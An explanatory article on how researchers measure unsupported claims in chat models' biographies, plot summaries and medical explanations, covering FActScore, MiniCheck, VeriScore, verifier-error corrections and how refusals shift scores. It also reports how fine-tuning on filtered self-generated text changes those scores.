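# Unsupported claims in chat models' biographies, plot summaries and medical explanations, before and after fine-tuning on filtered synthetic data

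## What counts as an unsupported claim, and what does fine-tuning change?

A chat model, also called an instruction-tuned model, is a language model that its developer has trained first on a very large body of text and then to follow instructions and answer users. When asked for the life of a minor painter, the plot of a film or the meaning of a medical term, it usually writes a few fluent paragraphs without looking anything up. Some of the statements will be true and some invented, all in the same tone. Researchers measure the proportion of true statements by splitting an answer into short statements and checking each one against a text they trust. They try to raise that proportion by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. Some of the most useful examples have been ones that the model wrote itself.

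### Eight claims about a botanist

Suppose a chat model answers a request for a biography as follows. (The answer, the botanist and the encyclopedia article about her are all inventions for illustration.)

> Ragna Stolpevik (1871–1952) was a Norwegian botanist from Bergen. She studied mosses and lichens, and her first paper appeared under her brother's name.

Marking this right or wrong as a whole would be crude, and going sentence by sentence helps less than one might think. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FACTSCORE*, found that about 40% of the sentences in ChatGPT's biographies mixed supported with unsupported information. Their remedy was to split the text further, into short statements that each carry one piece of information. They called these atomic facts. "Atomic claims" is the safer name, since plenty of them turn out not to be facts. The biography above contains eight:

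| Atomic claim | Encyclopedia article | Label | In reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| She was Norwegian | agrees | supported | true |
| She was a botanist | agrees | supported | true |
| Her birth year was 1871 | agrees | supported | true |
| She died in 1952 | has 1948 | unsupported | false |
| She came from Bergen | has Stavanger | unsupported | false |
| She studied mosses | agrees | supported | true |
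| She studied lichens | agrees | supported | true |
| Her first paper appeared under her brother's name | silent | unsupported | true (a letter in a museum archive confirms it) |

The encyclopedia article is the *reference text* here, the human-written text that researchers treat as the standard of truth. In work on biographies, plots and medical terms, it mostly comes from Wikipedia, and papers often call it gold data. A claim is *supported* if the reference text backs it and *unsupported* otherwise.

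*Factuality* is the percentage of an answer's atomic claims that the reference text supports, or S/T, where S is the number of supported claims and T is the total. For the botanist, it is 5/8, or 62.5%, so the unsupported-claim rate is 37.5%. The error rate is only 25%, because two of the eight claims are false. The third unsupported claim, about the brother, is true but still lowers the factuality score.

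If the model had replied that it knew nothing about Stolpevik, there would have been no claims to check, so Min and colleagues average S/T only over the prompts that a model answers. A model can therefore raise its average by refusing the prompts it would answer badly. Suppose it writes about four people with factuality of 90%, 80%, 20% and 10%, an average of 50%. If it learns to refuse the last two requests, its average rises to 85%, although it has learned no new facts. Its users may still be better off with the refusals. Leaving shaky claims out of an answer has a similar effect. Because a model's factuality can rise through either better knowledge or more caution, careful studies also report two other numbers. *Detail* is the average number of atomic claims in an answer that is not a refusal. The *abstention rate* is the percentage of prompts to which the model replies that it does not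 know or cannot answer.

### False, or only unsupported?

Min and colleagues judge claims by whether a given source supports them rather than whether they are true, because sources conflict and they think the standard should be a source that the model's users consider reliable. Some true statements therefore count as failures. To see how many, they searched the whole web for each of 30 unsupported claims from ChatGPT's biographies of little-known people and found support for three. One of the three concerned a memoir by Hibo Wardere that Google Books lists but Wikipedia did not mention.

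In a later comparison, *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) checked biographies by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, against web search results and, separately, against the subject's Wikipedia article. Of about 28 claims per biography, web results supported 12.0 and the Wikipedia article 5.5. Nearly every claim with support in Wikipedia also had support on the web. So of the 22 or so claims that a Wikipedia-only check rejects, at least 6.5, about three in ten, have support elsewhere. That is three times the share in the earlier check, but the methods differ considerably. The earlier check was small and covered obscure people, while the later one used an automatic checker that searched the article in 25-word windows and may have missed support that was there. Still, a noticeable part of any unsupported-claim rate based on Wikipedia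 is probably not error.

A claim's absence from a reference text can also be evidence against it. When the search-based assistant PerplexityAI listed *Cleopatra* (1934) among the notable films of the actress Julia Faye, Min and colleagues treated it as a contradiction, because her Wikipedia page did not mention the film and the film's page did not mention her. That inference is fair for a leading role, but it would not be for a first paper published under a brother's name.

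Some researchers add a third label to deal with this. The checking instructions in *ElementCheck* (2026), a method for scoring long texts, use the labels "support", "refute" and "not enough evidence". *HAD* (2025), which proposes a taxonomy of model errors, separates claims that contradict established knowledge from fabrications that reliable sources can neither confirm nor disprove. If the model had added that Stolpevik kept a tame jackdaw, a three-label scheme would separate that claim from the wrong birthplace, whereas a two-label scheme would give the same label to both and to the claim about the brother.

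Unsupported claims are commonly called "hallucinations", but researchers disagree on what the word covers. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reviewed 91 papers with the word in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought the field should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four had done so in their own work. Kim and colleagues argue that the distinction matters in practice because "I don't know" warns the reader in a way that a confident wrong date does not.

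### Where the claims come from

A chat model that answers without a search engine or supplied documents is *writing from memory*. The facts it states come from its parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three popular chat models for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, without web search. Each model gave a different title and university, and none gave the correct title or year.

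Unsupported claims come partly from *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge corpus. Kalai and colleagues prove that this stage can be expected to produce plausible falsehoods even if the corpus contains no errors. Their simplest example is birthdays. No pattern connects a name to a date, so the model can only memorise birthdays, and 364 wrong dates look just as plausible as the right one. If a fifth of the birthdays in the corpus occur exactly once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. The result assumes that the model is well calibrated, meaning roughly that its probabilities match how often things occur in the corpus, which the usual pretraining objective encourages.

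Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training turns it into a chat model, usually beginning with *supervised fine-tuning*. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark paper, documents one such recipe, in which the model trains on pairs of prompts and responses, still by predicting the next piece of text, and learns to imitate the responses. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, point out that each response shows the model how to answer (when to reply, at what length and with how much confidence) and also requires it to state particular facts. Some of these will be *unfamiliar facts*, ones that the model did not firmly learn in pretraining, and from them it may learn to supply confident detail whether or not it has the relevant knowledge.

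Later stages compare or score answers. In preference optimisation, developers train the model on pairs of answers, one marked as better, so that it favours the better kind. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and receives a reward for good ones. The reward may come from human ratings or, for "verifiable" tasks such as arithmetic, from a fixed rule that checks the result. Whether this discourages guessing depends on the marking scheme. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, guessing can raise the score but never lower it. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

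These later stages can change a model's biographies a great deal. The developers of OLMo 3, a model with seven billion parameters, published a copy after each stage, and Becker and colleagues asked every copy for biographies of the same 500 people:

| Copy of OLMo 3 after | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 9 | 4,638 | 30.7% |
| Preference optimisation | 200 | 5,230 | 45.7% |
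| Reinforcement learning | 229 | 4,860 | 51.8% |

The number of supported claims hardly changed, while unsupported claims fell from roughly 10,500 to 4,500 (calculated from the published shares). Much of that drop seems to come from refusals. On a second test, which covered a more varied set of 500 subjects and used web search as evidence, refusals rose only from 7 to 29 and the supported share barely changed, from 77.9% to 78.5%.

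### Training text that models write

All these stages need examples, which are slow and expensive for people to write. *Synthetic data* is training text that a language model writes instead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it has made post-training less labour-intensive, and the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that now produce instructions, dialogues and entire corpora for training other models. A model is also often trained on text it wrote itself.

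When a model writes training data, its mistakes go into the training set too. *FineInstructions* (2026), a project that generates training examples on a very large scale, warns that training on synthetic text may amplify the errors and biases of the model that wrote it. Its developers limit the damage by taking near-exact excerpts from existing documents, which a chat model writing from memory doesn't have. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (Newman and colleagues, 2025), the central experiment on this subject, found support for only 29.6% of the claims in biographies by Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small chat model. If that model were trained on those biographies unfiltered, about 70% of the claims in its training data would be unsupported. Becker and colleagues trained a different model on its own unfiltered answers and found no improvement over training on human-written ones. Afterwards,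 34.0% of its biographical claims had support, compared with 36.0% after training on the human-written answers.

Developers therefore filter synthetic data. *Know When To Fold 'Em* (2026), which deals with synthetic problems and solutions, stops the generating model partway through an answer if an early check fails. For factual writing, developers usually split each answer into atomic claims, drop the doubtful ones and merge the rest into a new text. An *external filter* keeps a claim only if a reference text supports it. An *internal filter* keeps a claim only if the model's hidden states (the intermediate numbers it computes as it processes text) or its repeated answers suggest that the model's knowledge supports it. A *probe* is a simple classifier that predicts from hidden states whether a claim is supported.

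### Why true text is not obviously the best text

Newman and colleagues print two biographies of Nicolas Sarkozy by Mistral-7B-Instruct, one from before and one from after fine-tuning on its own filtered text. The first is five paragraphs long and includes a second presidential term he never had. The second is a single paragraph and vaguer about his career. It still wrongly dates his election as president to 2002, a few lines after correctly giving his term as 2007 to 2012.

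Newman and colleagues tested whether more accurate training text makes chat models more factual, using three models of about seven billion parameters each. On book and film plots, Llama-2-7B-Chat had a factuality of 47.4% before fine-tuning. Training on human-written Wikipedia summaries lowered this to 25.8%. Training on its own summaries, after an internal filter, raised it to 59.2%, even though the reference texts supported only 72.8% of the claims in those summaries. Both kinds of training shortened its answers from 21 claims to about nine or ten. They also raised its abstention rate from zero to 6.5% with the Wikipedia summaries and 7.4% with its own.

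The factuality of Mistral's biographies rose from 29.6% to 54.9% after fine-tuning on Wikipedia text and to 76.6% after fine-tuning on the model's own internally filtered text, of which 85.6% had support. In both cases, detail fell from 63 claims to about ten. Refusals rose from about 1% of requests to 27% with Wikipedia text and 29% with the model's own text. Shorter answers and more refusals can explain some of the gain over the original model, but hardly the 22-point difference between the two kinds of training text, because detail and refusal rates were nearly the same for both.

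So a model can end up less accurate after training on true text than after training on its own partly wrong text and, in Llama's case, less accurate than with no further training. "Partly wrong" needs the same caution as the example of the botanist's brother, because the external filter can reject true claims. It rejected the statement that the German geologist Karl Georg von Raumer (1783–1865) died, which had passed the internal filter.

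## How is the unsupported-claim rate measured, and how far can it be trusted?

The filter that rejected the claim about von Raumer's death was a language model. Language models also do nearly all the work of producing a figure such as Mistral's 29.6%. One splits each biography into claims, another compares the claims with the reference text, and a person may never check either step. The models' mistakes can shift a score by ten points or more, and so can the choice of how to handle refusals.

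### FActScore, step by step

Most current methods descend from FActScore, which Min and colleagues published in 2023. The automatic version has five steps:

1. Send the model the prompt "Tell me a bio of" plus a name, and set aside any reply that declines to answer.
2. Cut the reply into sentences and have a language model break each sentence into atomic claims. The original splitter was InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI.
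3. Cut the person's Wikipedia page into passages of up to 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) and retrieve the five that best match the claim.
4. Show a second model, the verifier, these passages and the claim, followed by "True or False?", and record its answer.
5. Work out the share of supported claims in each reply, then average over replies.

In symbols, if reply y contains T(y) claims and the reference text supports S(y) of them, then

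f(y) = S(y) / T(y)

FActScore = the mean of f(y) over all replies that are not refusals.

FActScore gives each reply the same weight, whatever its length. If one biography has 9 of 10 claims supported and another has 20 of 50, the FActScore is the average of 90% and 40%, which is 65%. Pooling all the claims instead gives 29 out of 60, or 48%. Papers report both kinds of figure as the percentage of supported claims.

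The score depends heavily on the retrieval step. When ChatGPT judged InstructGPT's claims without passages, it put the score at 82.1%, while human checkers had put it at 42.5%. Even with passages, a smaller verifier accepted the claim that Samuel Oboh is Nigerian, probably because of his name, although Wikipedia describes him as a Canadian architect.

The human-labelled figure comes from a study that Min and colleagues ran before automating the method. They chose 183 people with Wikipedia pages, across five levels of fame and four world regions, and collected biographies of them from three systems. InstructGPT split the biographies into claims, freelancers corrected the splits, and a second group with fact-checking experience labelled every claim, at a cost of about $4 per biography. The share of claims labelled as supported was 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for PerplexityAI,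 which could search the web. The systems are long out of date, but researchers still test new verifiers on the labels.

The checkers had a third label, "irrelevant", mostly for claims that depend on an earlier unsupported one. If a biography invents a role in a television show, the separate claim that the named program is a television show becomes irrelevant. The published percentages imply that such claims count against the model, so one invention can count as two errors. If irrelevant claims were excluded, ChatGPT's share of supported claims would rise from 58.3% to about 65%.

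Min and colleagues' automatic version came within two points of the human score for each system, but no single verifier was that close for all three. A verifier can also come close to the human total while labelling many claims wrongly. As a verifier, ChatGPT labelled individual claims more accurately than a weaker verifier, yet it missed the human totals for InstructGPT and ChatGPT by five to seven points, because most of its mistakes were accepting unsupported claims. The weaker verifier came closer on those two systems because its mistakes cancelled out.

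### What MiniCheck and VeriScore change

Checking a biography's 26 to 41 claims against five passages each takes 130 to 205 checks, which is expensive with a large commercial model. *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) therefore introduced a small verifier with 770 million parameters, trained partly on examples designed to be hard for a verifier that only matches words. For each fact in a claim, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that support the fact only in combination, then a document that contained them. A second version of the document left out one of the sentences and so no longer supported the claim.

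MiniCheck takes a document and a claim and returns the probability that the document supports the claim. The claim counts as supported if that probability is above 50%. Tang and colleagues tested MiniCheck on ten human-labelled datasets using balanced accuracy, which is the average of a verifier's accuracy on supported claims and its accuracy on unsupported claims. Random guessing scores 50% on this measure, MiniCheck scored 74.7%, and GPT-4 scored 75.3%. Running the 13,000 test items cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4.

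They also found that splitting sentences into atomic claims before checking them did not reliably make verifiers more accurate. GPT-4 gained 0.3 points and MiniCheck lost 1.4. Splitting is still useful for measurement because a half-right sentence can then be given half credit.

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* uses MiniCheck for all its factuality scores and for its external filter. Mistral-7B-Instruct splits the generated text into claims, and MiniCheck checks them against the whole reference text, with no separate retrieval step.

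*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) changed the other parts of the procedure. FActScore's splitter extracts everything, which suits biographies but few other kinds of text. SAFE, a successor that checks claims through Google, also extracts everything, and Song and colleagues found "3.2 is a number" and "My grandpa assembled a TV" among its claims. SAFE also split a description of one museum, Longwood House, into four overlapping claims, the first being that Longwood House is a place.

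VeriScore splits each answer into claims, using the neighbouring sentences to replace words like "he" with a name, and keeps only claims about a checkable event or state. It then searches Google for each claim, and a verifier judges the claim from up to ten results. Human raters preferred VeriScore's claim lists to SAFE's in 93% of 360 judgements. VeriScore also replaces the simple average with a measure that rewards longer answers.

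### Where the splitter cuts

Good claim splitters rarely distort the text. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 claims from 15 answers by hand. One claim misstated the answer, 13 made no sense on their own, and the splitter had missed three others.

Splitters agree much less on how finely to divide text into claims. When Newman and colleagues ran their Mistral splitter on text that InstructGPT had split, the wording overlapped heavily, but only 40% to 49% of the claims were identical. *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) compares the output of several set-ups with claim lists that people wrote for 635 sentences. The best set-up, which used Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored 81.8 out of 100. The score depends on shared wording, so some of the shortfall is probably harmless paraphrase.

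The biography of Ragna Stolpevik, the invented botanist, shows what the cutting can do to a score. Split into eight claims, it scored 5/8, or 62.5%. A lazier splitter might produce four:

| Claim | Label |
|---|---|
| She was a Norwegian botanist from Bergen | unsupported (wrong town) |
| She lived from 1871 to 1952 | unsupported (wrong year of death) |
| She studied mosses and lichens | supported |
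| Her first paper appeared under her brother's name | unsupported |

The same text now scores 25%. *TriQua* (2026) objects that when a method bundles several details into one claim, one wrong year fails the whole claim, including the parts that were right. Splitting the text too finely has the opposite effect, because it adds claims that are easily supported, such as "1871 is a year".

*DecMetrics* (2025) describes a more serious fault, where a splitter alters a claim as it copies it, for instance by replacing a wrong birth date with the right one. The model under test then gets credit for the splitter's correction.

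Using the same splitter for every model in a comparison removes much of this problem, but perhaps not all of it. If a fine-tuned model writes short, plain sentences, the splitter has fewer chances to bundle several details into one claim than it does with a model that writes long sentences.

Medical text adds further difficulties. In *FactEHR* (2024), four language models split the same 2,168 clinical notes into different numbers of facts. *MedScore* (2025) introduces a separate splitting method for free-form answers to patients' medical questions and tests three sources for checking the claims: the verifying model's own knowledge, a custom reference collection and a searchable medical library. Explanations of medical terms read more like encyclopedia entries and are probably easier to split, but neither study tested this.

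### Wrong labels

Newman and colleagues tested MiniCheck on about 3,000 of the human-labelled claims from the 2023 study, covering claims about 100 people. It agreed with the human label 83.1% of the time, compared with 84.3% for GPT-4o, a much larger model from OpenAI, and 75.4% for Mistral-7B-Instruct. Labelling every claim as supported would have been right 57.4% of the time. Newman and colleagues noticed that MiniCheck tends to reject supported claims that are vague or that take some reasoning to confirm.

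Some of the disagreement comes from the human labels. In the 2023 study, pairs of human checkers agreed on 88% to 96% of claims, depending on the system. One pair disagreed over whether Gerhard Fischer was an inventor. The title of his Wikipedia article calls him one, but Alexander Graham Bell had invented the metal detector decades before Fischer patented it.

Later work has found similar problems in other datasets. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) reports ambiguous items and wrong human labels in the benchmarks used to rank verifiers. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025), people rechecked a human-labelled set of summaries by reviewing errors that a language model suggested, and the count of known errors rose from 1,627 to 2,131.

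Clinicians also disagree about whether claims are supported. For *VeriFact* (2025), three clinicians compared each of 13,290 statements with a patient's records, which took 1,618 hours. They agreed on 88.5% of the atomic claims from model-written summaries and 84.7% of the whole sentences. On some labels other than "supported", agreement was only between 31% and 51%. An automatic verifier judged against clinicians' labels can hardly score higher than the clinicians' agreement with each other.

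Newer and larger verifiers are still less accurate on some kinds of claims and evidence. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, tested six language models on 1,913 Japanese claims about misleading social media posts. All six were less accurate on claims that directly answered the user's question than on supplementary ones, and their scores fell when they had to find the evidence in longer or multiple sources. A full Wikipedia page is a long source, so the drop on longer sources may well apply to biographies.

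### What wrong labels do to a score

Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims, of which the reference text supports 200, and a verifier correctly labels 83% of the supported claims and 83% of the unsupported ones. It accepts 166 of the 200 supported claims and wrongly accepts 17% of the other 800, or 136 claims. The measured share of supported claims is therefore 30.2%, while the true share is 20%.

In general, let p be the real share of supported claims, a the verifier's hit rate on supported claims and b its hit rate on unsupported ones. The observed share o is then

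o = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b)

and solving for p gives

p = (o + b − 1) / (a + b − 1).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which Rogan and Gladen devised in 1978 for imperfect diagnostic tests. Lee and colleagues point out that an imperfect verifier makes low scores look too high and high scores too low.

To apply the formula to MiniCheck, one needs a and b separately. An overall agreement of 83.1% does not provide them. The simplest assumption is that both equal 0.83. The accuracy and the F1 score that Newman and colleagues report together point to something nearer 0.86 for a and 0.80 for b. The table applies both versions to Mistral-7B-Instruct:

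| Mistral's answers | Observed share | If a = b = 0.83 | If a = 0.86, b = 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, before fine-tuning | 29.6% | 19% | 15% |
| Biographies, after training on Wikipedia text | 54.9% | 57% | 53% |
| Biographies, after training on its own filtered text | 76.6% | 90% | 86% |
| Plots, before fine-tuning | 13.6% | −5% | −10% |

Verifier errors multiply the true difference between two models by a + b − 1, where a and b are the verifier's hit rates on supported and unsupported claims, as long as those rates are the same for both models. If the biography figures are roughly right, this factor is 0.66, so the measured gain of 47 points from training on the model's own text reflects a real gain of about 71 points.

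The result in the last row is impossible, so MiniCheck must behave differently on plots than on biographies. If b were 0.83 for plots, MiniCheck would accept about 17% of claims even if the reference text supported none of them, and an acceptance rate of 13.6% could hardly occur. Newman and colleagues checked MiniCheck only on biographies, so there is no sound way to correct the plot and medical scores.

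A judge's hit rates may also differ between two models writing on the same subject. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had one judge mark two models' answers to the same biology questions, and a + b − 1 was 0.38 for one model and 0.09 for the other. A correction that assumes shared hit rates can then make the estimates worse. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, it led to the wrong model being rated more accurate with high confidence.

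This is a concern for before-and-after comparisons because fine-tuning changes how a model writes, and MiniCheck has trouble with vague claims. But MiniCheck's accuracy would have to change a lot to explain away the main result. Suppose the two fine-tuned versions of Mistral in the table were equally good, each with 80% of its claims supported, and b stayed at 0.83. To produce the observed shares of 54.9% and 76.6%, MiniCheck would have to correctly label 64% of the supported claims in one set of biographies and 92% in the other. That seems unlikely for two sets of short biographies about the same people.

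Hand-labelling a sample of each model's output would give a usable estimate of its real unsupported-claim rate with fairly little work. In an example by Lee and colleagues, with hit rates of 0.9 and 0.7 and an observed share of 30%, labelling about 200 items narrows the real share to a range of ten percentage points.

### True claims that the reference leaves out

The formula corrects for the verifier's mistakes in reading the reference text, but not for information missing from that text. Newman and colleagues assume that each reference text contains everything relevant about its subject. In the two earlier checks on biographies, however, about one in ten and about three in ten of the claims that Wikipedia did not support had support elsewhere.

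Searching the whole web still leaves many claims unresolved. When Song and colleagues had people judge 320 claims against Google results, the results supported 176, contradicted nine and were inconclusive for the other 135. Some of the inconclusive claims were too vague to check, such as one about an unnamed review of nicotine research. For others, the results never mentioned part of the claim or the link between its parts. The 320 claims came from several kinds of writing, and biographies should be easier to check. Still, nearly all the "unsupported" labels in that sample meant that the evidence was missing or incomplete.

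If a share p of the claims is supported and a share u of the unsupported claims is true, the share of true claims is p + (1 − p) × u. For Mistral's biographies, the corrected share of supported claims was 19% before fine-tuning and 90% after training on its own text, a gap of 71 points. The gap in true claims would be 64 points if u were 10%, and 50 points if u were 30%. Incomplete references therefore exaggerate the gain, while verifier errors hide part of it, so the two may partly cancel. This rough calculation assumes that u is the same before and after fine-tuning, which nobody has checked.

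Research groups also differ in how they count claims that the source neither supports nor contradicts. Becker and colleagues use a verifier that can answer "Not known", and they drop those claims from the count. Newman and colleagues count them as unsupported. The Stolpevik biography still scores 5/8 under Newman's rule, but its score rises to 5/7, or 71%, under Becker's, which drops the claim about the brother. Scores from the two papers are therefore not directly comparable.

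### What a refusal is worth

Becker and colleagues asked Qwen 3 Instruct, a four-billion-parameter chat model from Alibaba, for 500 biographies. Only 60.5% of the claims it made were supported, but its FActScore was 79.3. The score was higher because the model refused 243 of the requests, and Becker and colleagues count a refusal as a perfect answer. Min and colleagues' original definition of FActScore leaves refusals out.

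It is possible to work backwards from the published scores and apply other rules to the same answers. The table does this for Qwen and for two of the OLMo 3 copies from the earlier comparison:

| Treatment of refusals | Qwen 3 Instruct | OLMo 3 after supervised fine-tuning | OLMo 3 after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score 100 (published) | 79.3 | 34.7 | 72.4 |
| Leave out | 59.7 | 33.5 | 49.1 |
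| Score 0 | 30.7 | 32.9 | 26.6 |

The later training stages more than double OLMo's score if refusals count as perfect answers, but lower it if refusals count as failures. Neither extreme seems right. "I don't know" is a good reply when the model would otherwise make up someone's biography, but a useless one when the question is about Marie Curie. Leaving refusals out avoids having to choose, but the score should then be reported with the refusal rate.

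The refusal count is also approximate. Newman and colleagues count a reply as a refusal if its first sentence contains a first-person pronoun, as in "I'm sorry" or "I don't know". They checked replies by hand and found that the rule worked well enough.

VeriScore folds accuracy and length into one number. In the notation of Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, a reply with S supported claims out of T has

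P = S / T and R = min(S / K, 1),

where K is the number of supported claims one expects from a full answer. The score is

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R),

or zero if the reply contains no supported claim. Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims in all the tested models' replies, which was 26 for biographies. Here is what happens to a short correct biography, a long mixed one and a refusal:

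| Reply | Claims | Supported | P | R | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | 6 | 6 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| Long and mixed | 40 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | – | – | 0 |

The long biography scores much higher than the short one, although half of its claims are unsupported. The short one would need twelve supported claims and no unsupported ones to beat it. Song and colleagues concede that the measure favours long answers. In their results, a later version of GPT-3.5 scored lower than an earlier one because its replies were about half as long.

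The ranking also depends on K. If K were 6, the short biography would score 1.00 and the long one 0.67. K is a median over the models tested, so adding a few that write long answers can lower the score of a model that writes short ones, even if its answers have not changed.

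## How often do chat models make unsupported claims before further fine-tuning?

Newman and colleagues started with three chat models as their developers released them, so the "before" scores in *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* already include the benefit of the developers' post-training. The reference texts still did not support 53% to 86% of the models' claims, depending on the model and the task. Published rates for larger and newer models range from under 4% to about 60%. Much of that range comes from differences in what the testers asked about and what they counted as an error.

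### Names, titles and medical terms

For the biographies, Newman and colleagues selected about 9,000 people from Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. The only conditions they mention are that the entry describes a human and that the person has an English Wikipedia page. They set aside 932 people for testing and used the same short prompt as FActScore.

The plots came from WikiPlots, a collection of plot summaries that Mark Riedl and John Bell extracted from Wikipedia in 2017. Newman and colleagues used about 3,000 titles of books, films and plays, 301 of them for testing. The prompt began "Write a summary of the plot of the book or film called", followed by the title and an instruction to leave out context and background. It didn't include the author or year, so a model could lose points by accurately describing a different work with the same title. Plots also needed an extra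 step before scoring, because a sentence such as "She then betrays him" is unclear by itself. Mistral-7B-Instruct filled in the missing names in each sentence, then split it into claims.

The medical set contained about 800 terms with their Wikipedia articles, and 100 terms were used for testing. One term is lymphogranuloma venereum, a sexually transmitted infection. The prompt was "Write an expert-level paragraph with [TERM] as a topic. Include numerical details." The request for numbers probably makes this task harder, since a model has to give specific figures, such as infection rates, even if it has learned them only partially.

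Each model answered every test prompt five times. The table gives the share of claims that MiniCheck, the automatic verifier, found support for, and the average number of claims in an answer:

| Task | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Gemma-7B-it | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 29.6% of 63 claims | 25.5% of 47 | 31.6% of 78 |
| Plots | 13.6% of 10 | 28.7% of 36 | 47.4% of 21 |
| Medical terms | 34.6% of 66 | 43.6% of 24 | 33.2% of 68 |

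The three models almost never refused. Mistral declined 1.2% of the biography requests, and every other refusal rate was zero. Llama therefore wrote a biography whether or not it had much information about the person, and a typical one contained about 25 supported claims and 53 unsupported ones.

Gemma has the highest percentage of supported claims on medical terms, but only about ten per paragraph, compared with about 23 for Mistral and Llama. Gemma's paragraphs are probably better for readers who can't check the claims, though those who can might prefer the longer paragraphs from the other two models.

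Small differences in the medical row could easily be due to chance, because the test covers only 100 terms. If the scores for individual terms have a standard deviation of 20 points, which is a guess, each average is uncertain by about four points either way. Chance could then explain the 1.4-point gap between Mistral and Llama, but probably not Gemma's nine-point lead.

All three models date from 2023 or early 2024 and were small even by the standards of the time.

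### Newer small models

On biographies, the newer small models that Becker and colleagues tested scored higher, with 60.5% of claims supported for Qwen 3 Instruct and 51.8% for the final version of OLMo 3. These scores may overstate the improvement, because both models refused nearly half of the requests and Becker and colleagues counted more leniently than Newman and colleagues did. When Qwen wrote a biography, it made about 39 claims, of which 15 or 16 were unsupported.

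Another result from Becker and colleagues suggests that Qwen's advantage comes mostly from its later training. They gave the four-billion-parameter Qwen 3 base model only ordinary supervised fine-tuning on Tülu 3, a large public collection of instructions and answers. The resulting model refused one of 500 requests and wrote short biographies, with about 16 claims each. Of its claims, 34.4% were supported. Although the base model dates from 2025, the biographies were about as unreliable as those of the 2023 chat models, even under the more lenient count.

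Luo and colleagues scored biographies by Qwen 3 models of three sizes with VeriScore's F1, which rewards both the share of claims that are supported and the number of supported claims. The models scored 35.3 with four billion parameters, 39.9 with eight billion and 43.5 with fourteen billion. Llama-3.1-8B, which they had first trained to write out its reasoning, scored 48.2, so a larger model doesn't always beat a smaller one from another family. A score of 35.3 would mean that roughly 21% of the claims were supported if every answer reached the measure's target number of supported claims, but nearly all the claims could be supported if the answers were much shorter. The larger Qwen models therefore give better answers by this measure, but not necessarily answers with a larger share of supported claims.

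### Large commercial models

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports error rates for biographies that much larger models wrote from memory. The company took prompts from FActScore and from LongFact, a set of questions that a language model wrote about people, places and general concepts. Its o3 model, which is trained to reason at length before answering, listed the claims in each answer. Other copies of o3 then checked the claims on the web, in batches of ten, and marked each one true, false or unsure.

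The table combines two OpenAI charts, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. The middle column covers LongFact questions about specific things, such as people and places.

| Model | Biographies from memory | LongFact objects from memory | Biographies with browsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 3.7% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 3.7% | 1.8% | 1.0% |
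| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 7.8% | 3.1% | 2.1% |
| o3 | 24.2% | 7.9% | 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 37.7% | 9.6% | 5.1% |
| gpt-5-main | 6.9% | 1.3% | – |
| GPT-4o | 5.6% | 1.1% | – |

The 3.7% for gpt-5-thinking isn't directly comparable with the 70.4% of Mistral's claims that lacked support, because the two were graded differently. OpenAI's grader could mark a claim "unsure", a label MiniCheck doesn't have, and could look for support anywhere on the web. Some of the gap is surely real, since OpenAI's models are far larger and better trained, but these two figures can't show how much.

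The grader makes mistakes too. OpenAI tested a similar grader on ordinary ChatGPT conversations and found that people agreed with 75% of its verdicts. When staff inspected the disagreements, they found that the grader tended to catch errors that the people had missed. The measured error rate could not be as low as 3.7% if the grader often rejected true claims, so any serious grading mistakes must come from accepting false ones.

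Newer models sometimes have higher rates of unsupported claims. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which came out after GPT-4o and reason at length before they answer, made several times as many errors in biographies as GPT-4o did.

Much of the drop from 37.7% for o4-mini to 3.7% for its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, may be due to more cautious answering. The charts give neither the number of refusals nor the length of the biographies, but Kalai and colleagues discuss the same two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. On that test, o4-mini answered almost every question and was wrong on 75%, while its successor declined 52% and was wrong on 26%. The successor's share of right answers was slightly lower, at 22% against 24%, so it apparently made fewer errors because it was much better at declining questions it would have got wrong.

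Anthropic reported in September 2026 that, without access to sources, its model Mythos 5.1 declines to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5. It gives more correct answers but also more incorrect ones, and its net score is about the same.

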